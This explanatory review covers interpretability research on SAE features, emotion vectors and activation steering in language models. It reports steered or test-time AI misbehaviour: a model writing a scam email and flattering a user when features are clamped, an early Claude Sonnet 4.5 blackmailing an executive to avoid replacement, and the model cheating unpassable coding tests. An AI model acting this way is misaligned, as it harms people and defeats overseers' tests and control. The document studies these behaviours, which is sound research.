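Ronge and colleagues got similar results with text on Llama, using an SAE feature for coffee in a middle layer. The feature activated on an English passage about a café and on its German and Japanese translations, but not on specialised terms such as "ristretto" and "crema". They also wrote sentences for each level of the 0-to-3 scale, and the feature's activation rose with each level. They had deliberately looked for a well-behaved feature, so the results show that such features also exist in an open model, but not that they are typical.

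### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

When asked about its physical form, Sonnet normally answered that it was an AI model and had none. Anthropic reports that after researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum, the model answered that "my physical form is the iconic bridge itself". It also mentioned the bridge in answer to almost any other question.

Anthropic then put a steered version of the model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, this version would suggest spending $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. If a user asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

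These answers are an independent check on the label, since they come from conversations where the SAE feature would normally be inactive. The transit feature passed a similar test. With that feature set to 5 times its maximum, the model's directions to a shop down the street changed from walking to walking across a bridge.

A large clamp like this one doesn't show that Sonnet relies on the direction when it answers an ordinary question about San Francisco. Showing that would require ablating the direction.

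Steering of this kind has also proved hard to reproduce. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (2025), David Louapre of Hugging Face tried to make Llama 3.1 8B obsessed with the Eiffel Tower. The best steering strength was about half the typical length of an activation at the chosen layer, and only a narrow range around it worked. The SAE feature's highest natural value was 4.77, so Anthropic's usual 5 to 10 times the maximum would have meant strengths of about 25 to 50, but Llama almost always produced gibberish above 20.

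Louapre could not explain why Sonnet tolerated such high multiples. The multiples may not be comparable across models, because ten times a feature's maximum could be small relative to the length of one model's activations and large relative to another's. The Sonnet study doesn't report the lengths needed to check this.

### A feature for errors in code

Abstract features are easier to test in code, because it is usually clear whether a line contains an error. Templeton and colleagues began with a short Python function meant to add two numbers, "left" and "right", but with "right" misspelled as "rihgt". One SAE feature in the smallest dictionary was active almost continuously from the misspelling onwards.

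That pattern fits several descriptions, such as "errors in Python", "spelling mistakes" and "misspelled variables", and the team tested them in turn. The feature was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme code, so it wasn't specific to Python. It was inactive on "turn rihgt" in English walking directions, so it didn't detect spelling mistakes in general. It was also active on a division by zero and on a function that received −1 as the number of times to repeat a word, neither of which involves a misspelling. The texts that activated it most included programs that read past the end of a list, added text to a number or asserted that 1 equals 2.

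The remaining description is "errors in code". Templeton and colleagues do not claim that this SAE feature covers every coding error. They suspect that many features represent different kinds of error.

When they then set the feature to 3 times its maximum, the model predicted that running a correct function would produce an error message. The predicted error was for adding two integers, which Python allows. When they set the feature to −5 times its maximum, the model predicted that the function with the misspelling would output 3, as it would have without the mistake.

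When the prompt ended with an extra marker for a new line of code, the same negative clamp made the model rewrite the function with the spelling corrected. Templeton and colleagues warn that this result depended on the exact wording of the prompt. Still, the correction suggests that the direction does more than make words like "error" more or less likely, because suppressing those words would explain the missing error message but hardly the repaired function.

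### A feature for addition

Another SAE feature was active on the names of functions that add numbers, even when the name itself didn't suggest addition. For example, it was active on "bar" if the code had defined that function to add its two inputs, but not if the code had defined it to multiply them.

It also handled functions that call other functions. The researchers wrote two programs in which "foo" adds and "goo" multiplies. The programs differed only in which of these "bar" calls:

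| What "bar" does | Is the SAE feature active on "bar"? |
|---|---|
| adds its inputs | yes |
| multiplies its inputs | no |
| calls "foo", which adds | yes |
| calls "goo", which multiplies | no |

The last two rows rule out the possibility that the feature only responds to a nearby plus sign. Both programs contain a plus sign and a multiplication sign, so such a feature would have been active in both. To get them right, the model has to work out what "bar" does from the definition of another function. This is the study's clearest example of a feature that doesn't depend on the token where it appears.

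The model also seems to use this feature. When the model had to give the output of a program containing an addition function, the feature had one of the ten highest attributions, which estimate how much each SAE feature affects the answer. In a separate test, the team gave the model a program that multiplies 1 by 2 and clamped the feature to 5 times its maximum activation. The model answered 2 without steering, but with the feature clamped it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

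We can't tell from a handful of short programs how the feature would respond to subtraction, addition inside a loop, or joining two pieces of text, which Python also writes with a plus sign. The team gives no error rates for either code feature.

### Where did Kobe Bryant play basketball?

Each experiment described so far involved changing one SAE feature and observing the output. Templeton and colleagues also looked for features that the model uses as intermediate steps. They gave it the text "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which Sonnet correctly completes with "Sacramento". Reasoning to this answer requires connecting Bryant with the Los Angeles Lakers, Los Angeles with California, and California with its capital.

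When the active SAE features were ablated one at a time, the five with the largest effects on the choice between "Sacramento" and "Albany", the model's most likely alternative, were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The prompt doesn't mention California, Los Angeles or the Lakers, so the model must have supplied these.

Someone who looked only at the most active features would probably have missed the important ones. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity across the prompt, the California feature 97th, and a feature for the Los Angeles area code 162nd. Attribution therefore identified the important features on this prompt much better than activity did. In the study's other worked example, which asks how a man who wants to be alone feels, a feature for sadness had one of the two largest effects.

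The researchers tested whether the California feature affects any question about Kobe Bryant, simply because texts about one often mention the other. They asked for the biggest rival of the team he played for, where the expected answer begins with "Boston". The features for Bryant and the Lakers again had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalries, enemies and competitors. The features for California and Los Angeles had little effect, which is good evidence that they had contributed to the first answer because that question was about a state.

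However, the experiment does not establish the order of the steps, because all the measurements come from one layer, where all these features are already present. The model may have moved from Bryant to the Lakers to California, or it may have retrieved several facts about Bryant at once.

The authors called this example cherry-picked because other comparisons and prompts gave less clear results. When they compared "Sacramento" with a different alternative, some of the important features were only broadly related to geography or trivia questions. They suspect that these features steer the model towards naming a city rather than completing the sentence with an empty statement. On some other prompts, the important features mostly represented the words of the input or the coming output, with no recognisable step in between, possibly because the relevant computation happens before or after the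 middle layer.

### Deception, bias and flattery

Anthropic studies features mainly for safety, so the team searched the dictionaries for concepts connected with harm. They found SAE features for secrecy, manipulation, hiding one's strength until the right moment, racist claims about crime, gender bias in professions, biological weapons and scam emails, among others. Clamping several of these changed the model's behaviour. When a user claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses", Sonnet normally pointed out that the phrase was old. With a feature for sycophantic praise clamped to 5 times its maximum activation, it called the user an unmatched genius. Clamping a feature for scam emails to 10 times its maximum made the model write one, which it otherwise refused to do.

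In one case, steering made the model more honest. When asked to forget a word, Sonnet claimed it had, which is impossible for a transformer that still has the word in its input. An SAE feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this answer. Clamping that feature to twice its maximum activation made the model repeat the word and explain that it can't forget things. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also led to a truthful answer. Researchers studying this behaviour probably wouldn't have thought to collect labelled texts about inner conflict, so the example supports the claim that sparse autoencoders can find unexpected concepts.

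Templeton and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the existence of such features. A model trained on many stories about liars will presumably represent lying, and needs to do so to recognise a lie, but this doesn't mean that it will lie. Likewise, Anthropic says the praise feature shows only that the model could be sycophantic, not that it will be. It would be more informative to know when these features are active, which the study didn't determine. Templeton and colleagues also say they haven't shown that any of the features are useful for safety.

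The same caution applies to features about the model itself. When users asked Sonnet how it felt or what it was like to be Claude, the most active features included those for ghosts and souls, robots, and AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The model might use these concepts only to say that it has no emotions and is harmless.

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the effects of steering rather than showing selected examples. It tested 29 SAE features from the same model, all related to social bias or politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed little between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply beyond that range. If the units are the same as in the first study, the Golden Gate Bridge and scam email demonstrations used strengths well outside that range.

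At least some of the features affect the model's answers at steering strengths between −5 and 5. A feature for opposition to abortion increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and two features for neutrality and balance reduced bias scores across nine categories. Ronge and colleagues object that features might leave MMLU scores unharmed simply because they have little effect on anything, but that explanation does not hold for these features.

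The side effects were harder to explain. Turning up the feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10%, perhaps because the model mentioned gender more often, but it also raised the age bias score by 13%. The feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. Anthropic concluded that the contexts in which a feature is active do not reliably predict how it affects the output. The measurements are noisy because they use ten sampled answers per question, and the 29 features tested are a tiny fraction of the dictionary. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a label based on the texts that activate a feature also describes the effects of its direction, even when a striking demonstration seems to confirm the label.

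## Are emotions stored as directions?

Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the unfinished text 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels' and studied what made "sad" more likely than "happy" as the next word. The text never names an emotion, so the model has to infer one from John's remark.

Several SAE features respond strongly to the start of any text. Leaving those aside, the team compared the most active features with the ones that had the largest effect on the answer, as measured by attribution or ablation:

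| SAE feature | What it responds to | Among the three most active? | Among the two largest effects on the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need to be alone | someone wanting time or space to themselves | yes | yes |
| "Be" | the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" | yes | no |
| "Alone" | the word "alone" | yes | no |
| Sadness | crying, grief and similar distress | no | yes |

The features for "be" and "alone", which describe the wording of the prompt, were active but were not among the main influences on the answer. The need-to-be-alone feature was active from the word "alone" onwards, and the sadness feature was active on "John feels". Templeton and colleagues conclude that the model has partly inferred John's mood by the middle layer, but that later layers still use what he said.

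Emotional and unemotional concepts can also lie close together. Around the SAE feature for inner conflict, the team found one region of directions about balancing trade-offs, next to another about opposing principles and legal conflict. Directions for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt were some distance away in the same neighbourhood, and the regions had no clean boundaries. A feature close to an emotional one therefore isn't necessarily emotional itself.

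### Separate emotions or one scale?

The John example shows that Sonnet has a direction for sadness and that this direction influences a choice between a negative and a positive word. It doesn't show that the model has a single negative-to-positive axis with sadness at one end and happiness at the other.

A sparse autoencoder needs separate features for the two ends of an axis, as with singular and plural, so the dictionary couldn't have shown directly whether sadness and happiness share an axis. Finding out would require checking whether their directions are nearly opposite, and the example contains no happiness feature to compare.

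Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) had earlier started from the opposite assumption. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, they looked for a single direction for sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text is, in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They used short film reviews in which the adjective and verb were either both positive ("incredible", "enjoyed") or both negative ("horrible", "hated"). Five methods, including a linear probe and a difference of means, gave similar directions in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99.

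One of these directions came from only 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, yet it also gave sensible readings on ordinary web text. The readings also depended on context. In "You never fail", the reading on "fail" began as negative and became positive in later layers. Such reversals happened in 96% of 27 examples with negation.

To test whether the model uses the sentiment direction, Tigges and colleagues paired positive and negative phrases from real film reviews and swapped only the component of their activations along that direction. The best direction, which they had trained for this kind of swap, reversed the model's prediction 53.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. Using two or three dimensions instead of one lowered the rate to 49.0% and 39.4%, respectively, so there was no sign that sentiment needed more than one. In a separate test, removing the sentiment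 direction reduced the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying reviews by 76%. Removing it only at commas reduced that accuracy by 36%, which suggests that the model collects the sentiment of a clause at the punctuation that ends it.

This is strong evidence for a direction that separates good reviews from bad ones. It is weaker evidence about emotions, because a method that compares positive with negative texts can only find a positive-negative direction. For example, *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) builds a steering vector by subtracting the average activation for negative passages from the average for positive ones, which gives a single vector however many emotions the passages contain.

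### How much of sentiment does one direction capture?

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, measured what such a direction leaves out. They took 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a booking, and had GPT-4o write one version of each with a good outcome and one with a bad outcome. Each pair came in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences, from specialists to children. For every pair, they subtracted the negative text's activation from the positive text's.

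Averaged over many events, these differences pointed in almost the same direction for every group of texts. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the averages had a median cosine similarity of 0.953 to 0.975 with a direction computed from other events. But the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference between a single pair of texts.

The two results are compatible because averaging cancels whatever is specific to one event. Much of the remainder is presumably event-specific, since good and bad outcomes need different words, but some of it varied consistently with tone and audience. In Llama, steering along the tone part of the remainder produced text that judges preferred as a match for the intended tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and 98.7% of the outputs kept the requested sentiment. The sentiment direction is therefore what positive-negative contrasts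 have in common, not the whole difference between, for example, a formal complaint and formal praise.

### 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a study in which they started with many separate emotions and then examined whether they share an axis. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) summarises the study, and Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) describes its method in order to repeat it.

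The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud". Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 12 short stories for every combination of an emotion and one of 100 topics, which makes 205,200 stories. The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it. The team ran them back through the model, took the residual stream about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and averaged it over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion e is

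v_e = (mean activation on stories about e) − (mean activation over all 171 emotions)

Each emotion vector is a difference of means, the average activation for that emotion minus the average across all the emotions. Because every emotion appears with the same 100 topics, the subtraction removes most of the effect of topic. The researchers also recorded activations on unemotional dialogues, found the main directions in which those activations varied, and removed these directions from every emotion vector.

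They then checked the vectors on new text. Across a large collection of documents, each vector was most active on passages connected with its emotion. Another test varied only the dose of the painkiller Tylenol that a user reported taking. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector became less active, so these vectors don't respond only to emotional words.

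### Do the vectors share a valence axis?

Psychologists often describe emotions on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to intense). To see whether the 171 vectors are arranged along these scales, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on.

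Hollowell reports that the first component explains about 27% of the variance and the second about 14%. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a set of human ratings from 1977, position on the first component correlated with rated valence at 0.81, and position on the second correlated with rated arousal at 0.66.

So there is a valence axis, but it doesn't replace the separate emotions. A small example shows how the two fit together. Let p, q, r and s be four orthogonal directions of length 1, with p standing for valence, and suppose that

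grief = −0.8p + 0.6q

fear = −0.8p + 0.6r

joy = 0.8p + 0.6s

Each vector has length 1. The cosine similarity is 0.64 between grief and fear and −0.64 between grief and joy, so the two unpleasant emotions lie close together and far from the pleasant one. The component along p separates joy from the other two but is the same for grief and fear, which differ only along q and r. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, valence and arousal together account for about 41% of the variance, so more than half comes from differences that neither scale describes.

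Two groups have repeated this analysis on open models. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set of 205,200 stories and ran them through Gemma 2 27B, a model without any training as an assistant. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, studied two smaller models with only nine stories per emotion, but had each model read stories written by the other as well as its own. The table gives the correlations with human ratings:

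| Model that read the stories | Model that wrote them | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Apertus 8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Apertus 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Apertus 8B | Apertus 8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |

The last four rows use the best layer for each figure and a different set of ratings, so they somewhat overstate the smaller models' results. Valence still appears in every case. Arousal depends heavily on the source of the stories, and van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Apertus's stories contain fewer signs of intensity.

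Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated either, despite the close match between 0.67 and 0.66. Arousal formed a clear second axis only in later layers and only with the full list of emotions. With random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43.

Part of the valence axis comes from the vocabulary of pleasant and unpleasant stories, which makes the axis less surprising. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 for valence in Gemma's token embeddings, before any layer had processed the text, compared with 0.18 for arousal. The valence direction also changed considerably between layers in both Apertus and Gemma 4 E4B. Valence was almost absent from the first half of Apertus's layers, and in Gemma 4 E4B it peaked early and then faded.

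### What happens when researchers steer with emotions?

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors were related to the model's choices. They listed 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose between pairs of them. According to Anthropic, the model tended to prefer activities that activated the vectors for pleasant emotions.

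That correlation alone is weak evidence that the vectors influence the model's choices. Fraud is unpleasant to read about, and the model has been trained to refuse to help with it, so the vectors would correlate with its choices even if they had no influence. But steering with a vector while the model read one of the options also shifted its choice, and vectors for pleasant emotions made it more likely to choose that option.

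In the best-known experiment, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The "desperate" vector became active as the model reasoned about how little time remained and decided to blackmail the executive. Without steering, the model blackmailed him 22% of the time. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that steering towards desperation raised this to 72% and steering the opposite way lowered it to 0%. These rates come from an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says the released model rarely behaves like this.

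A single valence axis would not explain the results for other emotions. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Steering away from nervousness increased blackmail, as steering towards desperation did, even though both emotions are unpleasant. The parts of the vectors that distinguish one unpleasant emotion from another evidently affect the model's behavior.

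The researchers found a similar pattern in programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In one, the model had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, was most active when the model considered a shortcut that would satisfy only the tests, and subsided once the shortcut worked. Steering towards desperation made such cheating more common, and steering towards calm made it rarer. In some cases the steered model cheated while its written reasoning showed no sign of desperation.

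### Whose emotion is it?

In the blackmail experiment, the "desperate" vector first became active when the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair quiet. Later, it was also active during the model's own reasoning as Alex. The same direction can therefore represent the desperation of someone in an email or the assistant's own.

Anthropic describes the vectors as "local", meaning they represent whichever emotion matters most for the current or upcoming text. While the model writes a story, the vectors track the character's emotions, and afterwards they may return to tracking the assistant's. A high reading on the "sad" vector therefore doesn't show who is sad, and one has to infer that from the text.

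The team also looked for a lasting emotional state by training a separate probe on dialogues. According to Hollowell, this probe failed on ordinary documents. The passages that activated it most had little emotional content, and its readings were very low. The researchers took these results as a sign of overfitting. A lasting state might still exist in a form that this probe can't detect. The researchers mention combinations of several directions, or information that attention layers retrieve from earlier tokens as needed.

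### Emotion or style?

Even with balanced topics, the vectors can still reflect differences in style. Stories about fear may tend to mention pounding hearts and use short sentences, and a difference of means includes these features along with the fear. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that vectors from such stories "may be biased toward stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion".

Hollowell searched 47,274 documents for the token on which each emotion vector in Gemma 2 27B was most active. For 52.6% of the vectors, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a word such as "the". Eight of the ten vectors for joyful emotions had the same top token, a digit in a placeholder that had replaced someone's name. Sixteen vectors for kinds of fear mostly peaked in the same few passages and behaved, in Hollowell's words, "as a single racing-heart detector". In the 148 cases where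 a top document contained the name of the emotion, the vector peaked on that word only 9 times.

These figures are less bad than they look, because random directions peaked on such uninformative tokens even more often, 66% of the time. Tigges and colleagues had found that models gather sentiment at punctuation and names, so a peak on a name's placeholder may be part of how the model stores the emotion. The surrounding passages usually fit the emotion, and every vector was clearly more active on its own stories than on ordinary text. The vectors seem good enough to find an emotional passage, but in real text they don't reliably separate "frightened" from "scared", and a single highlighted token is poor evidence of what a vector represents. Hollowell did no steering, so these results don't show whether Gemma uses the vectors.

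### Does any of this show that a model feels something?

Neither Anthropic study shows whether language models feel emotions. In the first, the sadness belongs to John, a character in a one-line story, and a model can represent sadness without being sad, just as it can represent lying without lying. In the second, the vectors influence what the assistant does, but they work the same way for fictional characters. Anthropic states that none of the findings show whether language models have subjective experiences.

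The dispute is over the phrase "functional emotions". Sofroniew and colleagues use it for behaviour that these representations drive and that resembles an emotional person's. The Decoder reported that many social media users accused Anthropic of treating technical functions as human experience.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross make a more specific objection. They would accept that a model without a body or conscious feeling had emotions if it showed two functions. The first is interpreting a situation according to context, which they think the vectors partly do. But they point out that brain studies have not found a consistent pattern of activity for each human emotion, so a fear vector that is the same every time looks to them more like knowledge of the word "fear" than like being afraid.

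The second function is to reorganise how the whole system works. A frightened person's attention narrows and their decisions speed up, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross see nothing comparable in Claude, where an emotion vector affects the output in the same way as any other information in the context.

Anthropic defends the vocabulary on practical grounds in its summary, published two months earlier. It argues that calling the model "desperate" refers to a measurable pattern of activity with known effects on behaviour, and that people who avoid such words may miss those effects. This answers the complaint that the term is empty, but not the psychologists' argument that it implies too much. The two sides largely agree on the evidence, since both accept that the model represents emotion concepts and that these representations change its output.

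The objection about reorganisation can be tested. Goldenberg and Gross argue that each pass through the network has a fixed structure, but attention heads select earlier tokens according to what the residual stream contains. Adding a fear vector could therefore narrow what the model attends to, and an experiment could measure whether it does and how long the change lasts. They offer no such measurement, but say that a sustained change of this kind across several parts of the system would persuade them.

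<!-- Note for the editor: S9 (the Sofroniew et al. paper) is unused. The researcher's note says the tool refused it as "not to be used" and asks you to confirm it; no confirmation was given here. The study is reported from S2, S4, S5 and S10 instead, so the detailed figures for preferences and reward hacking are missing. -->

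## Does a direction keep its meaning in new contexts?

The Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to text about the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. If directions are the basic units of what a model represents, most of them should transfer to new contexts in this way. A direction for toxic language found in insults about one group should detect insults about another, and a direction for factual statements should mean the same at the end of a conversation as at the start. Researchers tested this in 2025 and 2026, and many directions failed. But a direction can fail because it never represented the concept, and such a failure is little evidence of how the model stores that concept.

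### Directions that picked up the wrong property

Karlekar and colleagues arranged for this to happen. One of their concepts was grammatical number. In the training data, 95% of the singular subjects came in simple phrases such as "The grandfather", and 95% of the plural ones came with a relative clause such as "that the father visits". A direction could therefore score 95% by detecting relative clauses. They then tested the directions on data where the two properties were unrelated, and on data where the pattern was reversed. They did the same for harmful requests, where the misleading property was whether the user asked directly or disguised the request, for example as role-play. The table gives the percentage of correct classifications:

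| Concept and model | Method | Same pattern | No pattern | Reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, GPT-2 | Difference of means | 93.3 | 50.0 | 6.0 |
| Number, GPT-2 | Linear probe | 93.2 | 56.6 | 19.2 |
| Number, GPT-2 | CARE, shared direction | 99.4 | 90.9 | 84.5 |
| Harmful requests, Gemma 2B | Difference of means | 94.7 | 69.3 | 44.0 |
| Harmful requests, Gemma 2B | Linear probe | 94.5 | 70.8 | 46.5 |
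| Harmful requests, Gemma 2B | CARE, shared direction | 91.0 | 86.8 | 81.5 |

A detector that responded only to relative clauses would score 95, 50 and 5 on the number task, almost exactly what the difference of means scored. GPT-2 may well have a stable direction for number, but this method didn't find it.

CARE, their own method, also allows for a second cause of failure, which is that the model really does encode the concept differently in different contexts. It predicts the concept in context z with

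p = σ(w · x + r_z · x + b)

where the direction w is the same in every context and r_z, at right angles to w, belongs to context z alone. Training fits all of these together and needs to know the context of each example. Afterwards one can use w by itself, or add r_z if the context is known.

One of these two versions was the most accurate method in 28 of 30 comparisons. On Gemma 2B, the shared direction for harmful requests also correctly classified 79.7% of prompts in a separate dataset, compared with 66.5% for the best other method. But on Qwen2.5 7B with the pattern reversed, the shared direction reached 51.5% accuracy at one layer and 44.5% at another, no better than guessing.

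To tell the two causes apart, Karlekar and colleagues gave each example the context-specific part from the wrong context. They tested this on partly artificial activations whose structure they had chosen. The swap barely changed accuracy when one direction carried the whole concept, but lowered it sharply when the contexts had conflicting directions. The test therefore works where the answer is known, but these results don't measure how often real concepts depend on context.

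### What further training does to a direction

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) examined a proposed direction that separates reasoning from factual recall. It used 200 maths problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length, and compared the small model Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

In the original model, each of the 28 layers had its own difference-of-means direction, and each direction separated the two groups almost perfectly. A full linear probe did no better, which Nabi takes as evidence that a single direction is enough. But a linear probe also uses a single direction, so the comparison can't show whether other directions matter. "Mathematical vocabulary" may also be as good a label for the direction as "reasoning", because a classifier that used only word frequencies got 96% right.

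After GRPO, a newly fitted direction separated the groups just as well, but its cosine similarity with the old one averaged only 0.45 and fell to 0.17 in the middle of the network. The activations themselves had also changed. For the same text, last-layer activations from before and after GRPO had an average cosine similarity of 0.49.

Nabi did not report how well the old direction works in the new model. It might still work at many layers, since a cosine of 0.45 means it captures 45% of the distance between the new group averages, compared with about 3% for a random direction in this space. Still, anyone who uses a direction after further training needs to check it again.

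### Why does steering fail on some prompts?

Even within one model and one dataset, adding the same vector can have opposite effects on different questions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B with difference-of-means vectors on 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Steering had the intended effect on average, but it made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

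Too little data doesn't explain this, because vectors computed from different samples of 200 or more examples were nearly identical. But changing the format of the training prompts produced vectors for the same behaviour that had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 and steered about equally well. This makes it hard to call any one of them the direction for that behaviour.

Steering worked best where the differences for individual questions pointed the same way and the two groups of activations barely overlapped. In a longer thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that adding a constant vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly. Nonlinearity is one possible explanation, but there are more ordinary ones.

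**Correlated concepts.** *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) warns that some steering vectors may work only because of biases in the prompt template. Steering towards one behaviour can also change another. Raj (2026) measured this side effect in four models in *How Far Can You Steer?* and found that the cosine similarity of the two behaviours' directions predicted it only modestly.

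The effect of steering along a direction can depend on the starting activation. Suppose a later neuron activates only when the value along the direction exceeds 3, and we add 2 to that value on every prompt. The neuron will activate on a prompt that starts at 2.5 but not on one that starts at 0.5. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted the prompts on which steering had failed by type of failure. In the most common type, which made up 30% to 90% of cases depending on the group of tasks, the activation had started on the negative side of the direction. In another 10% to 27%, the model was unusually sensitive to small changes in the activation.

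**Damage at high strength.** *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) attributes the repetitive text that strong steering produces to activations drifting away from natural ones. For each of seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, Raj chose the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping the estimated drop in scores on three standard benchmarks within a limit. Raj then tested these choices on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 37.5% of the choices had the intended effect and stayed within the limit. The share rose to 72.7% with a limit of 3 points and 76.8% with a limit of 5. Some of the successful choices still damaged abilities that the three benchmarks don't measure.

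Vectors this large may also work more crudely than their names suggest. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the steering vectors were much larger than the models' natural changes in activation. When the researchers changed which label stood for which answer, the unsteered models followed the new scheme, but the effect of steering did not reverse, and part of it remained tied to a particular word.

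### The cylindrical account

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that steering would be uneven even if every concept had a fixed direction. Consider one prompt, and let v be the step from its activation to one that gives a fluent answer expressing the target concept. This step is usually a mixture of concepts. For example, an answer in French might also be more formal:

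v = French part + formal part = (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, −0.5) = (1, 0)

The components at right angles to v, 0.5 and −0.5, cancel out. A real steering vector is an average over many prompts, so it will differ slightly from v. For example, (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3) both have a cosine similarity of 0.96 with v, but the first leans towards French and the second towards formality. Their components along the French direction are 0.92 and 0.49, so the first might change the language while the second only makes the English more formal.

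With more dimensions, a steering vector can deviate from v at any angle around it. Gao and colleagues summarise these angles in a plane perpendicular to v, which gives a picture of a cylinder around each prompt, with v as its central axis. Some sectors of the plane help the target concept appear and others delay it. One can measure how far a steering vector deviates from the axis, but not which sector it falls in. The helpful sector depends on the mixture of concepts in v, which one can't determine from v alone when there are more concepts than dimensions.

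They tested this with 100 concepts on Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. To estimate v, they compared the activation for each prompt with the activation for the same prompt plus an instruction to include the concept. When they shrank the part of the steering vector perpendicular to v, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text stayed coherent for longer. The theory predicts this, but we would expect it even without the theory, because shrinking one part of a vector shortens the whole vector, and a shorter vector should both steer the text less and disrupt it less.

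In another test, prompts with similar v did not need similar steering strengths (the correlation was −0.034). This again fits the theory, but it would also fit any other theory in which v doesn't determine the outcome. Noise in measuring the required strength would also weaken the correlation. Other measurements, such as the starting activation, may still help predict the outcome of steering.

The account is useful here mainly because it shows that steering with the same vector can work on one prompt and fail on another even when concepts keep the same directions. Uneven steering is therefore weak evidence that directions change their meaning.

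### Facts that change sides during a conversation

Stronger evidence comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B and wrote yes-or-no questions on basic facts, with "yes" correct as often as "no". They gave the model each question with both answers and recorded the residual stream at the word "Yes" or "No". A linear probe then learned to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. To follow the probe's direction through a conversation, they used a margin:

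margin = sum over the questions of (reading for the factual answer − reading for the non-factual answer)

A negative margin means that the non-factual answers now lie further towards the "factual" side.

Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction that gave factual answers a higher reading than false ones. It flipped almost at once when a user declared that it was "opposite day" and the model gave a few reversed answers. An "ethics" direction flipped in the same way. The researchers suspected that the first direction represented the answer expected of the model, which is normally the factual one. They therefore fitted a new direction on questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to give factual answers a higher reading in both cases.

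The new direction flipped too, in a more selective way. The team replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end, the margin had become negative for questions on the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). For general questions it stayed positive. The model's own answers changed in the same pattern:

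| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after consciousness conversation | Correct after chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

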